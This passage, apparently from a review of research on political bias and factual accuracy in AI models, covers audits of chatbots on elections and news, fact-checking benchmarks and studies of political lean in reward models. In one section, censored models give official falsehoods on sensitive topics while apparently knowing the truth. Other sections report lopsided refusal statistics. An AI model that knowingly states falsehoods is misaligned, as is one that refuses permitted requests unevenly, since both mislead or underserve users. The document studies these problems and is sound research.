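| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95 | 77 | 18 |
| GLM 5.2 | 99 | 92 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97 | 97 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70 | 83 | −14 |

(The last drop differs by a point from the figures beside it because of rounding.)

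Three of the four Chinese models dropped by 55 to 78 points, so the pattern persists in models newer than those Pan and Xu tested. GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, dropped by only 7 points, less than GPT-5.6 Sol did, so a model's country of origin doesn't determine how it will behave. A filter run by Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts sent to that model (50 claims in four framings each). The model might therefore answer more of them when someone else hosts it.

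These figures do not measure factual accuracy, because declining to write a post is different from denying that something happened, and a model may soften a claim for good reasons. For example, one of the 50 called Taiwan "a de facto independent nation", and a careful writer could accept "de facto independent" but hesitate over "nation". To measure accuracy, Quelle and colleagues would need to turn the same claims into plain questions.

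Current models are less reticent than this about politics in general. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) tested political even-handedness and found refusal rates of 1 per cent for GPT-5.5, 3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7, 8 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10 per cent for Grok 4.3. DeepSeek V4 Pro usually failed to write the China-critical posts, but its refusal rate in this test was only 7 per cent. In *Clash of Languages*, 11 models refused about 1 per cent of requests for political writing, and three of them accounted for 84 per cent of the refusals.

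Rare refusals can still be lopsided. The models in that study declined to argue against a position 2.9 times as often as they declined to argue for one. In *Framing the Narrative*, Llama models declined the same question more often when the user's biography was conservative. If models did the same with factual questions, conservative users would get fewer correct answers even if every answer the models gave was correct.

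### Do the models lack the facts or withhold them?

A model may fail to answer a question about Tiananmen Square because it lacks the facts or because it has learned to withhold them. The user is equally uninformed in both cases, but the remedy differs. A model that lacks the facts needs better training text or a search tool, but more facts may not help if it has learned to withhold them.

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) found good evidence that models withhold facts they know. They asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions on sensitive topics, including the Tiananmen protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models often gave false answers but occasionally answered the same questions correctly. When asked to judge their own false answers, the models could often recognise them as false, almost as well as an uncensored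 model could. A model that lacked the facts should have difficulty doing either.

The models probably withhold some facts and lack others, but the results don't measure how common withholding is. The researchers started with 960 questions and kept those that Qwen3 32B answered least accurately, favouring questions it sometimes answered correctly over ones it always refused. This selection makes hidden knowledge easier to find. The answer key consists of facts from GPT-4.1 mini, checked by a second model, so errors shared by both models could remain. Recognising a falsehood is also easier than recalling the truth. For example, someone may know that Liu Xiaobo was not a Japanese scientist without being able to describe his life.

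Withholding can also make the refusal index misleading. If a censored model is made to answer a question it refused and gives an official falsehood, the index counts that answer as wrong. The refusal then looks like sensible caution, even though the model may have had the right answer. Before using the index on censored topics, researchers would need to test separately whether the model contains the correct information.

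## Audits of chatbots on news, elections and fact-checks

Most of the experiments so far ask a model fixed questions without giving it web access. People who ask a language model when to register to vote, or whether a politician told the truth, usually use a finished chatbot that can search the web. Audits test these products, or close copies of them, on current events. They can catch errors that a fixed test misses, such as when a chatbot finds an old web page and presents last year's deadline as this year's.

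Like several of the earlier experiments, though, most audits lack a matched set of neutral questions. Their error rates show how far to trust a chatbot on politics, but not whether it made the errors because the questions were political.

### Errors in answers about the news

Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes an audit that tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok with 3,136 prompts on subjects from foreign affairs to everyday consumer questions. Former cabinet officials, economists, journalists and other experts from both US parties defined what a good answer looks like. Forum AI then adjusted a set of AI judges until they agreed with the experts 86 per cent of the time. These judges, rather than the experts, scored the 12,542 answers.

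Forum AI is a company that used its own judging technology in this audit. It wants AI developers and the public to rely on such assessments, so it has a commercial interest in finding problems that its technology can measure. The figures may still be correct, but this interest is a good reason for someone else to repeat the audit.

The judges scored accuracy and neutrality separately:

| | Answers with at least one factual error (%) | Direction of neutrality failures |
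|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 9 | Left 16 times as often as right |
| Gemini | 25 | Left 5 times as often as right |
| Claude | 41 | Left 13 times as often as right |
| Grok | 43 | Right 4 times as often as left |

ChatGPT made the fewest factual errors, yet its neutrality failures were the most lopsided. A ranking by political slant would therefore be a poor guide to accuracy. (The ratios don't show how often each chatbot failed the neutrality check. Across all four, almost a quarter of answers did.)

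The accuracy figures count answers with at least one error, which penalises long answers. If 98 per cent of a chatbot's claims were right and its errors were independent, about 10 per cent of its answers would contain an error at 5 claims per answer, and about 40 per cent at 25. Two chatbots with the same error rate per claim could therefore differ as much as ChatGPT and Claude do just because one writes longer answers. Errors per claim would be a fairer comparison.

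Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that a chatbot's answer about the midterm elections had a 90 per cent chance of a material flaw, meaning a factual error, partisan slant or poor sources. Nearly 36 per cent of election answers contained a factual error, so more than half were flawed only in their slant or sources.

The 36 per cent is a little above the 30 per cent for all subjects, but this may not mean that politics makes chatbots less accurate, because the finance results show that they can reach these error rates without any political controversy. Claude made errors in 43 per cent of its answers about finance and markets, slightly more than its overall rate, and Grok in 37 per cent, slightly less than its overall rate. Typical mistakes were a share price that was off by a few dollars or a market date that was off by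 a day. Finance isn't a matched control, though, because its answers are full of exact and fast-changing numbers.

NewsBench could be more informative about politics if Forum AI also recorded which political side each factual error favors. In a comparison of childcare costs, for example, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all made mistakes that exaggerated how unusual the United States is, by overstating American costs, understating foreign ones or misreading international benchmarks. One example proves little, but a count across thousands of errors would show whether the chatbots' mistakes favor the same side as their opinions.

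### The same question on different days

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff scored the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

The first report, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, takes its title from answers that change from one day to the next. Such changes affect every audit that asks each question only once. A chatbot that gets each of the 22 questions right on four days out of five would average 17.6 correct answers, but its daily score would usually fall between 14 and 21. Two auditors could therefore test it properly and report accuracies of 64 and 95 per cent. Auditors who ask the questions daily can't separate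 this random variation from real changes to the product unless they also repeat questions on the same day.

Accuracy was mixed. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central piece of misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions. Chatbots commonly presented old policies or figures as current, and several gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations. The same errors could occur on questions that are not politically charged, such as one about bin collections.

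### Voting rules before the US midterms

In October 2026 the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) published interim results from a much larger audit, conducted by the public affairs firm Dewey Square Group. The audit covered 151,872 answers from seven products, with questions about 63 closely fought races (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). NPR covered it the day before the vote (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*).

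Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of that story, reports that in October 13.9 per cent of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 per cent contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. Claude and Copilot together accounted for three quarters of the clear errors. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

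Anthropic replied that IFPG had collected some of the answers through a programming interface (API), where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG said it had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved how Copilot responds to election questions.

NPR asked five chatbots to recommend candidates to three invented New York voters. All five declined at first. After two or three prompts, including a claim that the user was in a hurry, four gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative voter. OpenAI called the experiment unrepresentative because it set out to elicit a particular response. That is a fair point about how often voters would see such lists, and a recommendation isn't a factual error. Anthropic said that Claude's two lists responded to the criteria in the prompts, and that requests for voting advice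 made up about 0.01 per cent of US conversations with Claude in one week of September. Meta answered in general terms, and SpaceX, which makes Grok, did not reply.

The 13.9 per cent figure is a serious problem for voters, but it is weak evidence about contested topics because voting deadlines, though political, are hardly contested. Republicans and Democrats may disagree about whether a state should accept late postal ballots, but they can look up the current deadline and agree on what it is.

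An audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, tested both kinds of question. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) collected 2,400 answers from six models in June 2026, with search switched on. For each of ten states, they asked 15 practical questions, such as "Can I vote by mail in Arizona?", and 5 leading questions about disputed claims, such as whether an FBI investigation confirmed fraud in 2020. They asked each question once in English and once in Spanish.

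In English, 71 per cent of the practical answers were accurate and complete. Another 16 per cent were incomplete or unclear, 6 per cent were outdated and 6 per cent were inaccurate. GPT-5.5 did best, with 89 per cent accurate and complete, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash with 84 per cent. The other four models scored between 61 and 66 per cent.

On the disputed claims, the models refuted 91 per cent and affirmed only 1 per cent. This does not show that they do better on contested questions than on uncontested ones, because the two scales measure different things. A practical answer could not get the top mark if it left out a step that a voter needed, while an answer about fraud passed if it rejected the central claim, even if some of its details were wrong. People scored the practical answers, and a language model scored the others.

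Some of the disputed claims are also partly true. Five of the six models failed to refute a question about "ballot harvesting" (collecting other people's postal ballots) in North Carolina. State officials ordered a new election in one congressional district after the 2018 vote because of illegal handling of postal ballots. ISD referred to that case in one question and asked in another how many other elections could have been affected without anyone knowing. Nobody can give a number, so an answer that ISD scored as ambiguous may have been accurate.

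The practical errors mostly came from rules that had changed or had exceptions. Arizona voters had five calendar days after the 2026 election to fix a mismatched signature on a postal ballot. Every model except Gemini gave the deadline as five business days, the rule under an earlier law. In Utah, a postal ballot should include four digits from an ID number, but officials will still count it without them if the signature matches. The signature check appeared in 10 of 12 answers to direct questions about this rule. Of 36 answers to broader questions about postal voting, only 9 mentioned the digits, and only 4 of those explained the signature check.

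Language affected answers to practical questions much more than responses to disputed claims. The share of practical answers that were accurate and complete fell from 71 per cent in English to 55 per cent in Spanish, mainly because the Spanish answers left things out. The refutation rate for disputed claims fell only from 91 to 89 per cent. De la Fuente and colleagues think famous fraud claims are easier to refute because journalists have already debunked them at length. If so, models may do worse on new or local rumours.

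The ISD figures come from states with recent rule changes or past controversies, so they probably overstate the national error rate. Five of the six models also ran through a programming interface, so Anthropic's complaint about the IFPG study may apply here too.

Even a test of the real product can go out of date before it ends. States United's *AI and Elections* tested ChatGPT and Google AI on voter questions in two rounds and found that accuracy was improving, although answers were often incomplete. According to CyberScoop, Google's product changed between the rounds, in February 2026, when it stopped writing summaries for election queries in private browsing mode and showed only links. The two rounds therefore partly tested different products.

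### Party positions when the evidence is poor

An audit of a chatbot with live search can't easily show whether an error came from the model or from the web pages it found. *Polistemics* removes that uncertainty by supplying the evidence itself, but it doesn't test a real product. It tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash with questions about the positions of 15 parties in the German and Dutch elections of 2025. Three smaller models judged each reply on whether it was faithful to the evidence, impartial in tone and suitably confident.

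The overall German scores were high, at 91.8 per cent for Claude, 91.3 for GPT and 86.6 for Qwen. The three averaged 97 per cent when the evidence was clear, but 86 per cent when the relevant passage was missing, 85 when it was vague and 80 when two passages contradicted each other. When the evidence was vague, the models told the user so only 61 per cent of the time.

Claude and GPT also had different weaknesses, despite almost identical totals. GPT always declined to answer when the evidence was missing, which earned it a perfect score on those questions. But when two German passages conflicted, it often adopted whichever came first. Claude usually mentioned both conflicting passages, though it didn't cover either fully. When the evidence was missing, it said so but then often answered from memory.

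Answering from memory may be less of a fault than the score implies for a user who wants correct facts. When Claude answered from memory, 93 per cent of its answers matched the party's real position, compared with 79 per cent of Qwen's. These answers lose marks because the supplied evidence didn't support them. That rule makes sense for parties that change their positions after a model's training ends, but it means that the scores measure how closely models stick to the evidence more than how accurate they are.

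Some problems also appeared only when parties were scored separately. When the evidence was clear, scores for individual German parties ranged only from 94 to 99 per cent. When it was missing, Qwen scored 28 points lower on the left-wing party Die Linke than on the others, largely because it answered from memory more often. Replacing party names with neutral labels changed little when the evidence was clear, except that GPT toned down the parties' language less. So the names seem to matter mainly when the model has to fill gaps in the evidence. Language models did all the judging, with no human check, and they disagreed most about whether a reply had toned down a party's language.

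### Missing information or faulty judgement?

A chatbot can get a political claim wrong because it lacks the facts or because it judges them badly. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tried to find out which cause matters more. They collected 24,611 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated between 2007 and 2024, and compared 15 models on a sample of 6,137. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or reply that they lacked the information.

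The main measure is macro F1. For each rating, precision is the share of the model's uses of that rating that were correct, and recall is the share of claims with that rating that the model found:

**F1** = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for the six ratings, so a model can't score well by always choosing the most common one. The researchers tested the models alone, with built-in web search where available, and with six summaries of PolitiFact articles that a separate program picked as most relevant to the claim.

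| Macro F1 | Model alone | With web search | With PolitiFact summaries | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, scored 0.27 on its own and 0.90 with the summaries. Reasoning by itself helped the tested models little, and all of them are now old. Where it did help, it added 0.06 on average. Search helped the OpenAI models a lot but didn't help Gemini, probably because Gemini rarely cited anything it had found.

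Without help, GPT-4o chose the right rating for 27 per cent of claims, less than the 31 per cent a program would have got by always answering "False". The task is harder than telling truth from falsehood, because the difference between "False" and "Pants on Fire" is whether a claim is also ridiculous, which is partly subjective. DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the much weaker GPT-3 got nearly 70 per cent of PolitiFact claims right when it had to choose only between true and false.

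The experiment doesn't quite support the researchers' conclusion that models are limited mainly by access to the right information and reason well enough once they have it. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* repeats that conclusion. Every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the six supplied 98 per cent of the time, so a model could score about 0.90 by finding it and copying the rating. Web search offered a similar shortcut, since GPT-4o linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 46 per cent of its replies.

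The models rarely overruled the fact-checkers. A model with a strong political bias might have rejected verdicts against the side it favoured, but there is little sign of that here. To test the models' judgement, the researchers would need to supply the evidence from each article without the verdict. If the scores stayed near 0.90, missing information would explain most of the errors, whereas a fall to 0.5 would mean that the models had misjudged facts they were given. Adding fact-checks of non-political claims, such as celebrity rumours, would show whether the models misjudge political claims in particular.

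Models may not give users the right information even when it exists. Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims circulating online both before and after its journalists wrote about them.

### When an advocacy group writes the test

In *Artificial Ignorance* (Watts Up With That?, 2026), the conservative-leaning research group Just Facts accuses leading models of "political falsehoods" and advises users to verify chatbots' answers. That advice is sound regardless of how the models scored. But a group that chooses both the questions and the answer key can produce a bad score even if every answer in the key is true.

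The answer to a factual question can depend on which official statistic is used, as two hypothetical questions about the United States show. The first is whether child poverty rose in 2022. The Census Bureau's official measure barely moved, from 15.3 to 15.0 per cent, but its supplemental measure, which also counts taxes and benefits, more than doubled, from 5.2 to 12.4 per cent, after an expanded tax credit for parents expired. The second is whether violent crime rose that year. The FBI's first estimate, based on police records, showed a fall of 1.7 per cent, while the Justice Department's household survey, which includes crimes not reported to the police, showed a rise from 16.5 to 23.5 incidents per 1,000 people aged 12 or over.

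Suppose a model says that child poverty rose and violent crime fell. A conservative group could grade it against the official poverty measure and the household crime survey, and score it 0 out of 2. A progressive group could grade the same answers against the supplemental poverty measure and the FBI crime figures, and score them 2 out of 2. Both groups would be using real government data, and both could publish their sources in full.

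Naming the measure in each question would settle these two disputes, but people could still object to the choice of questions. To address that, an opposing group could write half of the questions and report the results for each half separately. If a model did badly only on the conservative half, readers could check whether it had the facts wrong or the questions were unfair.

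## What training for truthfulness does to political leaning

To reduce a model's factual errors, developers can train it to prefer true statements to false ones. A 2024 experiment found that reward models trained this way usually scored left-leaning political statements higher than right-leaning ones, even when the training statements were about nonpolitical subjects such as planets and film stars. The experiment does not support the claim that truthfulness leans left or that truthful models must be biased.

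### How a reward model learns

A reward model is usually a language model with a small added component that turns its internal state into a single score. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard training method. Each example contains a prompt and two answers, one marked as better (chosen) and one as worse (rejected). The model scores both, and the difference between the scores r gives a probability that the chosen answer is better:

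**P(chosen is better)** = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected))

**Loss** = −log P(chosen is better)

If the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, which raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's.

The pairs usually record which answer people preferred, but a developer can also pair true answers with false ones. The formula doesn't specify why one answer is better, so if the true answers are also longer or more cheerful, the model may learn to reward length or cheerfulness.

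### From simple facts to political statements

For *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on four sets of true and false statements:

| Dataset | Content | True example | False example |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite misconceptions | Saying "Bloody Mary" to a mirror shows you your reflection | It summons Bloody Mary |
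| FEVER | Claims based on Wikipedia | Usain Bolt is a sprinter | Usain Bolt is incapable of competing in sports |
| SciQ | Science questions | The ozone layer protects the earth from UV radiation | It protects the earth from pollution |
| Generated facts | 4,000 simple statements by GPT-4 and Gemini | Orangutans are great apes | Saturn is the fourth planet from the sun |

The researchers started from three models in Pythia, a family of open base models. The three have 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The researchers trained each model on each dataset five times, using a different split of the data each time.

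The researchers then gave the reward models TwinViews, a collection of 13,855 pairs of political statements that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written. Each pair has a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that the law should require paid family leave, and the right-leaning one is that employers should decide.

Left-leaning statements scored higher on average than right-leaning ones in 11 of the 12 combinations of four datasets and three model sizes. Three existing reward models, which other developers had trained on human preferences, also leaned left.

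The lean usually grew with model size. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, found a similar pattern when they compared chat models' answers with the positions of German parties. But Fulay and colleagues adjusted all the parameters of the smallest Pythia model and used a lighter training method for the two larger ones, so only the comparison between those two isolates size. Larger models' scores may also be more spread out in general, which would widen the gap between left and right without any stronger preference.

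A regression shows how the lean varied by topic. The table gives the average score of left-leaning statements minus that of right-leaning ones, so a negative number means the right-leaning statements scored higher.

| Topic | Trained on human preferences | Trained on truth |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1.37 | 0.07 |
| Renewable energy | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| Labour unions | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Minimum wage | 0.60 | 0.01 |
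| Healthcare | 0.54 | −0.02 |
| Death penalty | 0.48 | −0.15 |
| Taxation | −0.13 | −0.03 |

Taxation is the only topic here on which both groups favoured the right. The truth-trained models did so more strongly on the death penalty.

The typical truth-trained model scores left-leaning and right-leaning statements almost equally. The regression's baseline lean, before any adjustment for topic, is 0.05 points, which by the formula above gives the left-leaning statement a 51 per cent chance of being the better one. Even for labour unions, the chance is only 56 per cent. These averages include the smallest models, so the largest ones probably lean further.

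The lean researchers find can also depend on how they measure it. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models with answers to American opinion surveys. Two of them, UltraRM and a model from OpenAssistant, were among the models that favoured the left on TwinViews. On the surveys, however, the seven most closely matched people from the South with less formal education, which does not fit the usual picture of a left-leaning chatbot.

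### A lean is not a factual error

Most TwinViews statements are normative, like the pair on family leave, so a reward model that prefers one side has not made a mistake. Some pairs contain empirical claims, for example that clean energy investment will create jobs or that subsidies for it distort the market. But both of these claims can be true, and nobody has marked either as right or wrong.

The experiment therefore shows a political leaning but doesn't show a loss of accuracy. To measure accuracy, the researchers would need pairs of true and false statements about political topics, balanced between the two sides.

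The experiment also does not show that truth training moved the models to the left, because a base model gives no reward scores to compare with theirs. Fulay and colleagues leave open whether training for truth produces more or less political bias than training for something else.

### Hidden politics and differences in style

Fulay and colleagues removed all the political content they found in the truth datasets before training the models, and the lean was still there. That content would have been the simplest explanation for the lean. They found it by searching for political keywords and checking the matches by hand. It made up about 2 per cent of TruthfulQA and less than 1 per cent of the other three datasets. SciQ, for example, had 35 items on climate change.

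That makes obvious political content an unlikely cause. The search could still have missed facts that divide people without sounding political. For example, the researchers listed 19 topics, from taxes to the media, for a second check by GPT-3.5, and evolution fits none of them.

Style is harder to rule out as an explanation. False statements in FEVER often use words such as "only" and "incapable", and a TwinViews statement against same-sex marriage says that marriage should "only" be between a man and a woman. A model that had learned to associate "only" with false statements would score that statement lower even if the model had no political leaning.

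To test whether style explained the political lean, the researchers trained a much simpler model, which counts words and two- or three-word phrases, on each dataset. If style was the cause, this model should show the lean too. It did for the generated facts, so style is the most likely explanation there. For the other three datasets, its scores were not clearly related to the Pythia models' scores.

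I think this check rules out less than it seems to. A word counter trained on science questions has no data on most of the words in a statement about unions. It also treats "incapable" and "undermine" as unrelated. A language model could learn that negative statements tend to be false and apply this to negative words that never appeared in training. Several of the published right-leaning examples are negative in tone, such as the claims that benefits discourage work and that subsidies waste money.

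The left-leaning and right-leaning statements may also differ in quality. One right-leaning example proposes minimising investment in public transport and leaving people to rely on private vehicles, which few conservatives would choose as their best argument. The researchers checked a sample of 300 pairs and found that nearly all the statements had the intended leaning, but a statement can be recognisably conservative and still be a poor version of the conservative case. If GPT-3.5 wrote the left's case better, the reward models may partly be responding to the quality of the writing.

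### Associations from pretraining

A reward model starts as a language model, so it may already link some political positions with truth or quality before anyone trains it to give scores. Communications of the ACM's *Identifying Political Bias in AI* mentions this as one possible explanation for the result, along with the idea that no dataset is completely objective.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for the claim in its title. The researchers trained reward models from Llama and Gemma, two families of open models, on identical preference data. They then had the reward models score one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Those built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about achievement and freedom, and those built on Gemma to words about love and relationships. The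 pretrained models already showed the same difference. The difference between the reward models shrank as the researchers added preference data, but took roughly 100,000 pairs to mostly disappear.

These values are not left or right, so the study does not directly explain the TwinViews result, but it makes inheritance plausible, especially where the truth dataset is small. The generated facts, for example, provide at most 2,000 pairs, so much of what Pythia had learned earlier could persist.

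Pythia was trained on The Pile, a public collection of text. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) took large samples from The Pile and five other training datasets and had two language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Training data | Used for | Left-leaning (%) | Right-leaning (%) | Ratio |
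|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46 | 1.75 | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13 | 1.38 | 2.27 |
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84 | 2.17 | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pretraining | 3.06 | 1.85 | 1.66 |
| Example answers | OLMo 3, fine-tuning | 2.27 | 0.36 | 6.28 |
| Preference pairs | OLMo 3, fine-tuning | 1.88 | 0.42 | 4.46 |

In each of the six datasets, more than 90 per cent of documents are neutral, but left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones. The true imbalance may be larger, because on a test set of news articles the labelling method found 75 per cent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 per cent of the left-leaning ones.

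Ceron and colleagues then compared the data with the models' own positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state. For the documents, they measured the stance on each issue as:

**Stance** = (supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

The data for the models were repeated answers to 239 statements from European voting advice tools. The average correlation between the two was 0.88. For Pythia it was 0.66 (confidence interval −0.09 to 0.93), partly because Pythia gave many unusable answers. The evidence is therefore weakest for Pythia, the model family that Fulay and colleagues used.

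The pretraining datasets also agree almost perfectly with one another across the eight issues (an average correlation of 0.96), so the 0.88 correlation between a model's positions and its training data would probably be nearly as high for data it never saw. Ceron and colleagues note that correlation does not establish cause. A better test would be to train two copies of a model on different mixtures of political text and compare them.

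Still, the OLMo 3 base model already took the same sides as the finished one. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) also found that base models' policy recommendations lean left, though less than those of chat models. In *Only a Little to the Left* (2025), models trained to follow instructions leaned further left than those that weren't, although the measurements were often unstable. These results suggest that part of the lean comes from pretraining and that later training usually adds to it.

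### Does the evidence itself lean left?

The remaining explanation is that some left-wing positions fit the evidence better, so a model that learns to recognise truth will favour them. In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, Hagendorff (2025) argues that honest models must lean left because denial of climate change and vaccine efficacy is more common on the far right.

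The argument that evidence explains the left lean is a good one for climate change and vaccines, where a test of balance can penalise a model for being correct, but it doesn't extend to whether employers should have to offer family leave. It also fits the topic results poorly. If evidence drove the lean, the lean should be especially large on climate change, yet the truth-trained models leaned only 0.07 points left on that topic and 0.23 on labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about values.

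Hagendorff cites the TwinViews experiment as showing that training for truth increases left-leaning bias, but the experiment didn't measure bias before training, so it can't show an increase. A left lean can also come with either more or fewer errors, as the directional gap in economics suggests.

The lean's growth with model size doesn't show whether it comes from evidence or association, since larger models learn more of both from their training text. A more useful experiment, which Fulay and colleagues don't report, would swap the labels and train reward models to prefer the false statements. If the lean depends on truth, whether through evidence or association, it should reverse. If the models still lean left, the truth labels are not the cause, and the base model or the wording of TwinViews is a more likely explanation.

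Inherited associations seem the most likely main cause, with style and the quality of the statements contributing an unknown amount. The evidence is indirect, because nobody has yet traced the lean inside the Pythia models.

### One model before and after alignment training

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) did examine the internals of a different model, Llama 3.1 8B. This model has a base version and an "Instruct" version, which Meta trained further on example answers and preference pairs. The further training was general alignment training for helpfulness and safety, not for truthfulness in particular.

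As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. In earlier work, Tam had trained a simple classifier to tell from the Instruct model's hidden states whether a tweet came from a Republican or a Democratic member of Congress. Given one tweet from each party, it would rank them correctly about 94 per cent of the time. The classifier's weights **w** define a partisan direction, and the position of a hidden state **h** along it is:

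**Partisan score** = **h** · **w**

Tam gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences, most of them about politics. The base model often took a side. It continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege". The Instruct model described the healthcare proposal neutrally and listed arguments on both sides of the abortion debate. The base model's partisan scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25, and the Instruct model's only from −0.01 to 0.39.

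Next, Tam broke the hidden states down into 32,768 smaller components (features) and identified five with recognisable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden. Some of the five became active in the base model, but all of them stayed at zero for every sentence in the Instruct model. Tam then artificially added two of these features while the models were writing. With the anti-Biden feature added, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the Instruct model kept describing them neutrally.

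Tam concludes that alignment training left the partisan direction in place but cut its connection to what the model writes. The first claim is well supported, because the classifier could not work on the Instruct model if the direction were gone. It is also unsurprising, since any model that understands American politics should be able to tell the parties apart, an ability that reflects knowledge rather than bias.

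"Cut" is too strong a word, because the connection may only be weak. In Tam's earlier work, pushing the same Instruct model along the whole partisan direction changed its text and reversed its stance on some questions. In the new experiment, the single features moved the partisan score by at most 1.5 points, compared with 12 for the whole direction at the same setting. The comparison of score ranges is also uncertain, because Tam trained the classifier only on the Instruct model and warns that the base model's scores may not have a partisan meaning.

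One small model from 2024 gave balanced answers while still containing detailed information about partisanship. A single case doesn't show how common this is, but it does show that balanced answers don't prove a model has no political lean. Forced-choice tests still find a left lean in newer models. In Törnberg and Schimmel's audit, six models averaged between −0.42 and −1.23 on the Political Compass test, on a scale from −2 (left) to 2 (right). Tam suggests that such tests may create the apparent lean by not allowing a balanced answer.

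In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) told eight models, including Llama 3.1 8B, to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. In the Llama model, the internal directions for "liberal" and "good" were unrelated without a persona, strongly aligned under the liberal persona, and opposed under the conservative one. Classifiers that the researchers had trained on uncontroversial facts also rated the truth of controversial statements differently depending on the persona. These results suggest that a model's internal link between truth and politics can depend on the prompt, which would make it harder to correct permanently.

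Neither study measured whether the models' answers were correct, but Tam's method could be used to test this. A researcher could ask the model factual questions, half with correct answers that favor one party and half with correct answers that favor the other, and steer it along the partisan direction as it answers. If only the tone changed, the model's partisanship would be separate from its knowledge of the facts. If the answers changed too, steering should raise accuracy on one half of the questions and lower it on the other.

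## Training models to treat factual and value questions differently

Whether a minimum wage law was a mistake is partly an empirical question and partly a normative one, and a developer could train a model to handle the two parts differently. The model should answer the empirical part according to the evidence, whichever side that favors, and present the normative part even-handedly. Training it on true and false statements about planets and film stars does not teach it to do this. Two training methods from 2026 make real progress on even-handedness, but neither checks a model's political facts against an answer key, so their effect on accuracy is unknown.

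### One question, two scores

To answer the earlier question of whether California's fast-food wage law was a mistake, a model should first separate the factual question of how the law affected pay, jobs and prices from the value question of whether the gains to some people outweigh the losses to others.

The next step is to answer each part. A good reply might say that pay rose by about 7 to 11 per cent, that estimates of job losses range from about zero to about 3.5 per cent, and that the studies disagree. It could then give the best case for the law (most workers gain far more than the few lose) and the best case against it (every customer pays more, and some people lose their jobs).

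The last step is to score each part separately. The factual part needs answers that someone fixed in advance, with one mark each for the pay rise, the range of job losses and the disagreement between studies. The normative part gets one mark for the supporters' case, one for the critics' case, and one for not presenting a verdict as a fact. Here are the scores for three invented replies:

| Reply | Facts | Fairness | Average | Product |
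|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and even-handed | 3/3 | 3/3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Even-handed, but every figure is invented | 0/3 | 3/3 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Accurate, but gives only the critics' case and declares the law a mistake | 3/3 | 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

If the training reward were the average of the two scores, the reply with invented figures would still earn half the full reward. Multiplying the scores reduces its reward to zero. A purely normative question has no facts to score, so the fairness score would have to be the whole reward.

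### How the laboratories define the goal

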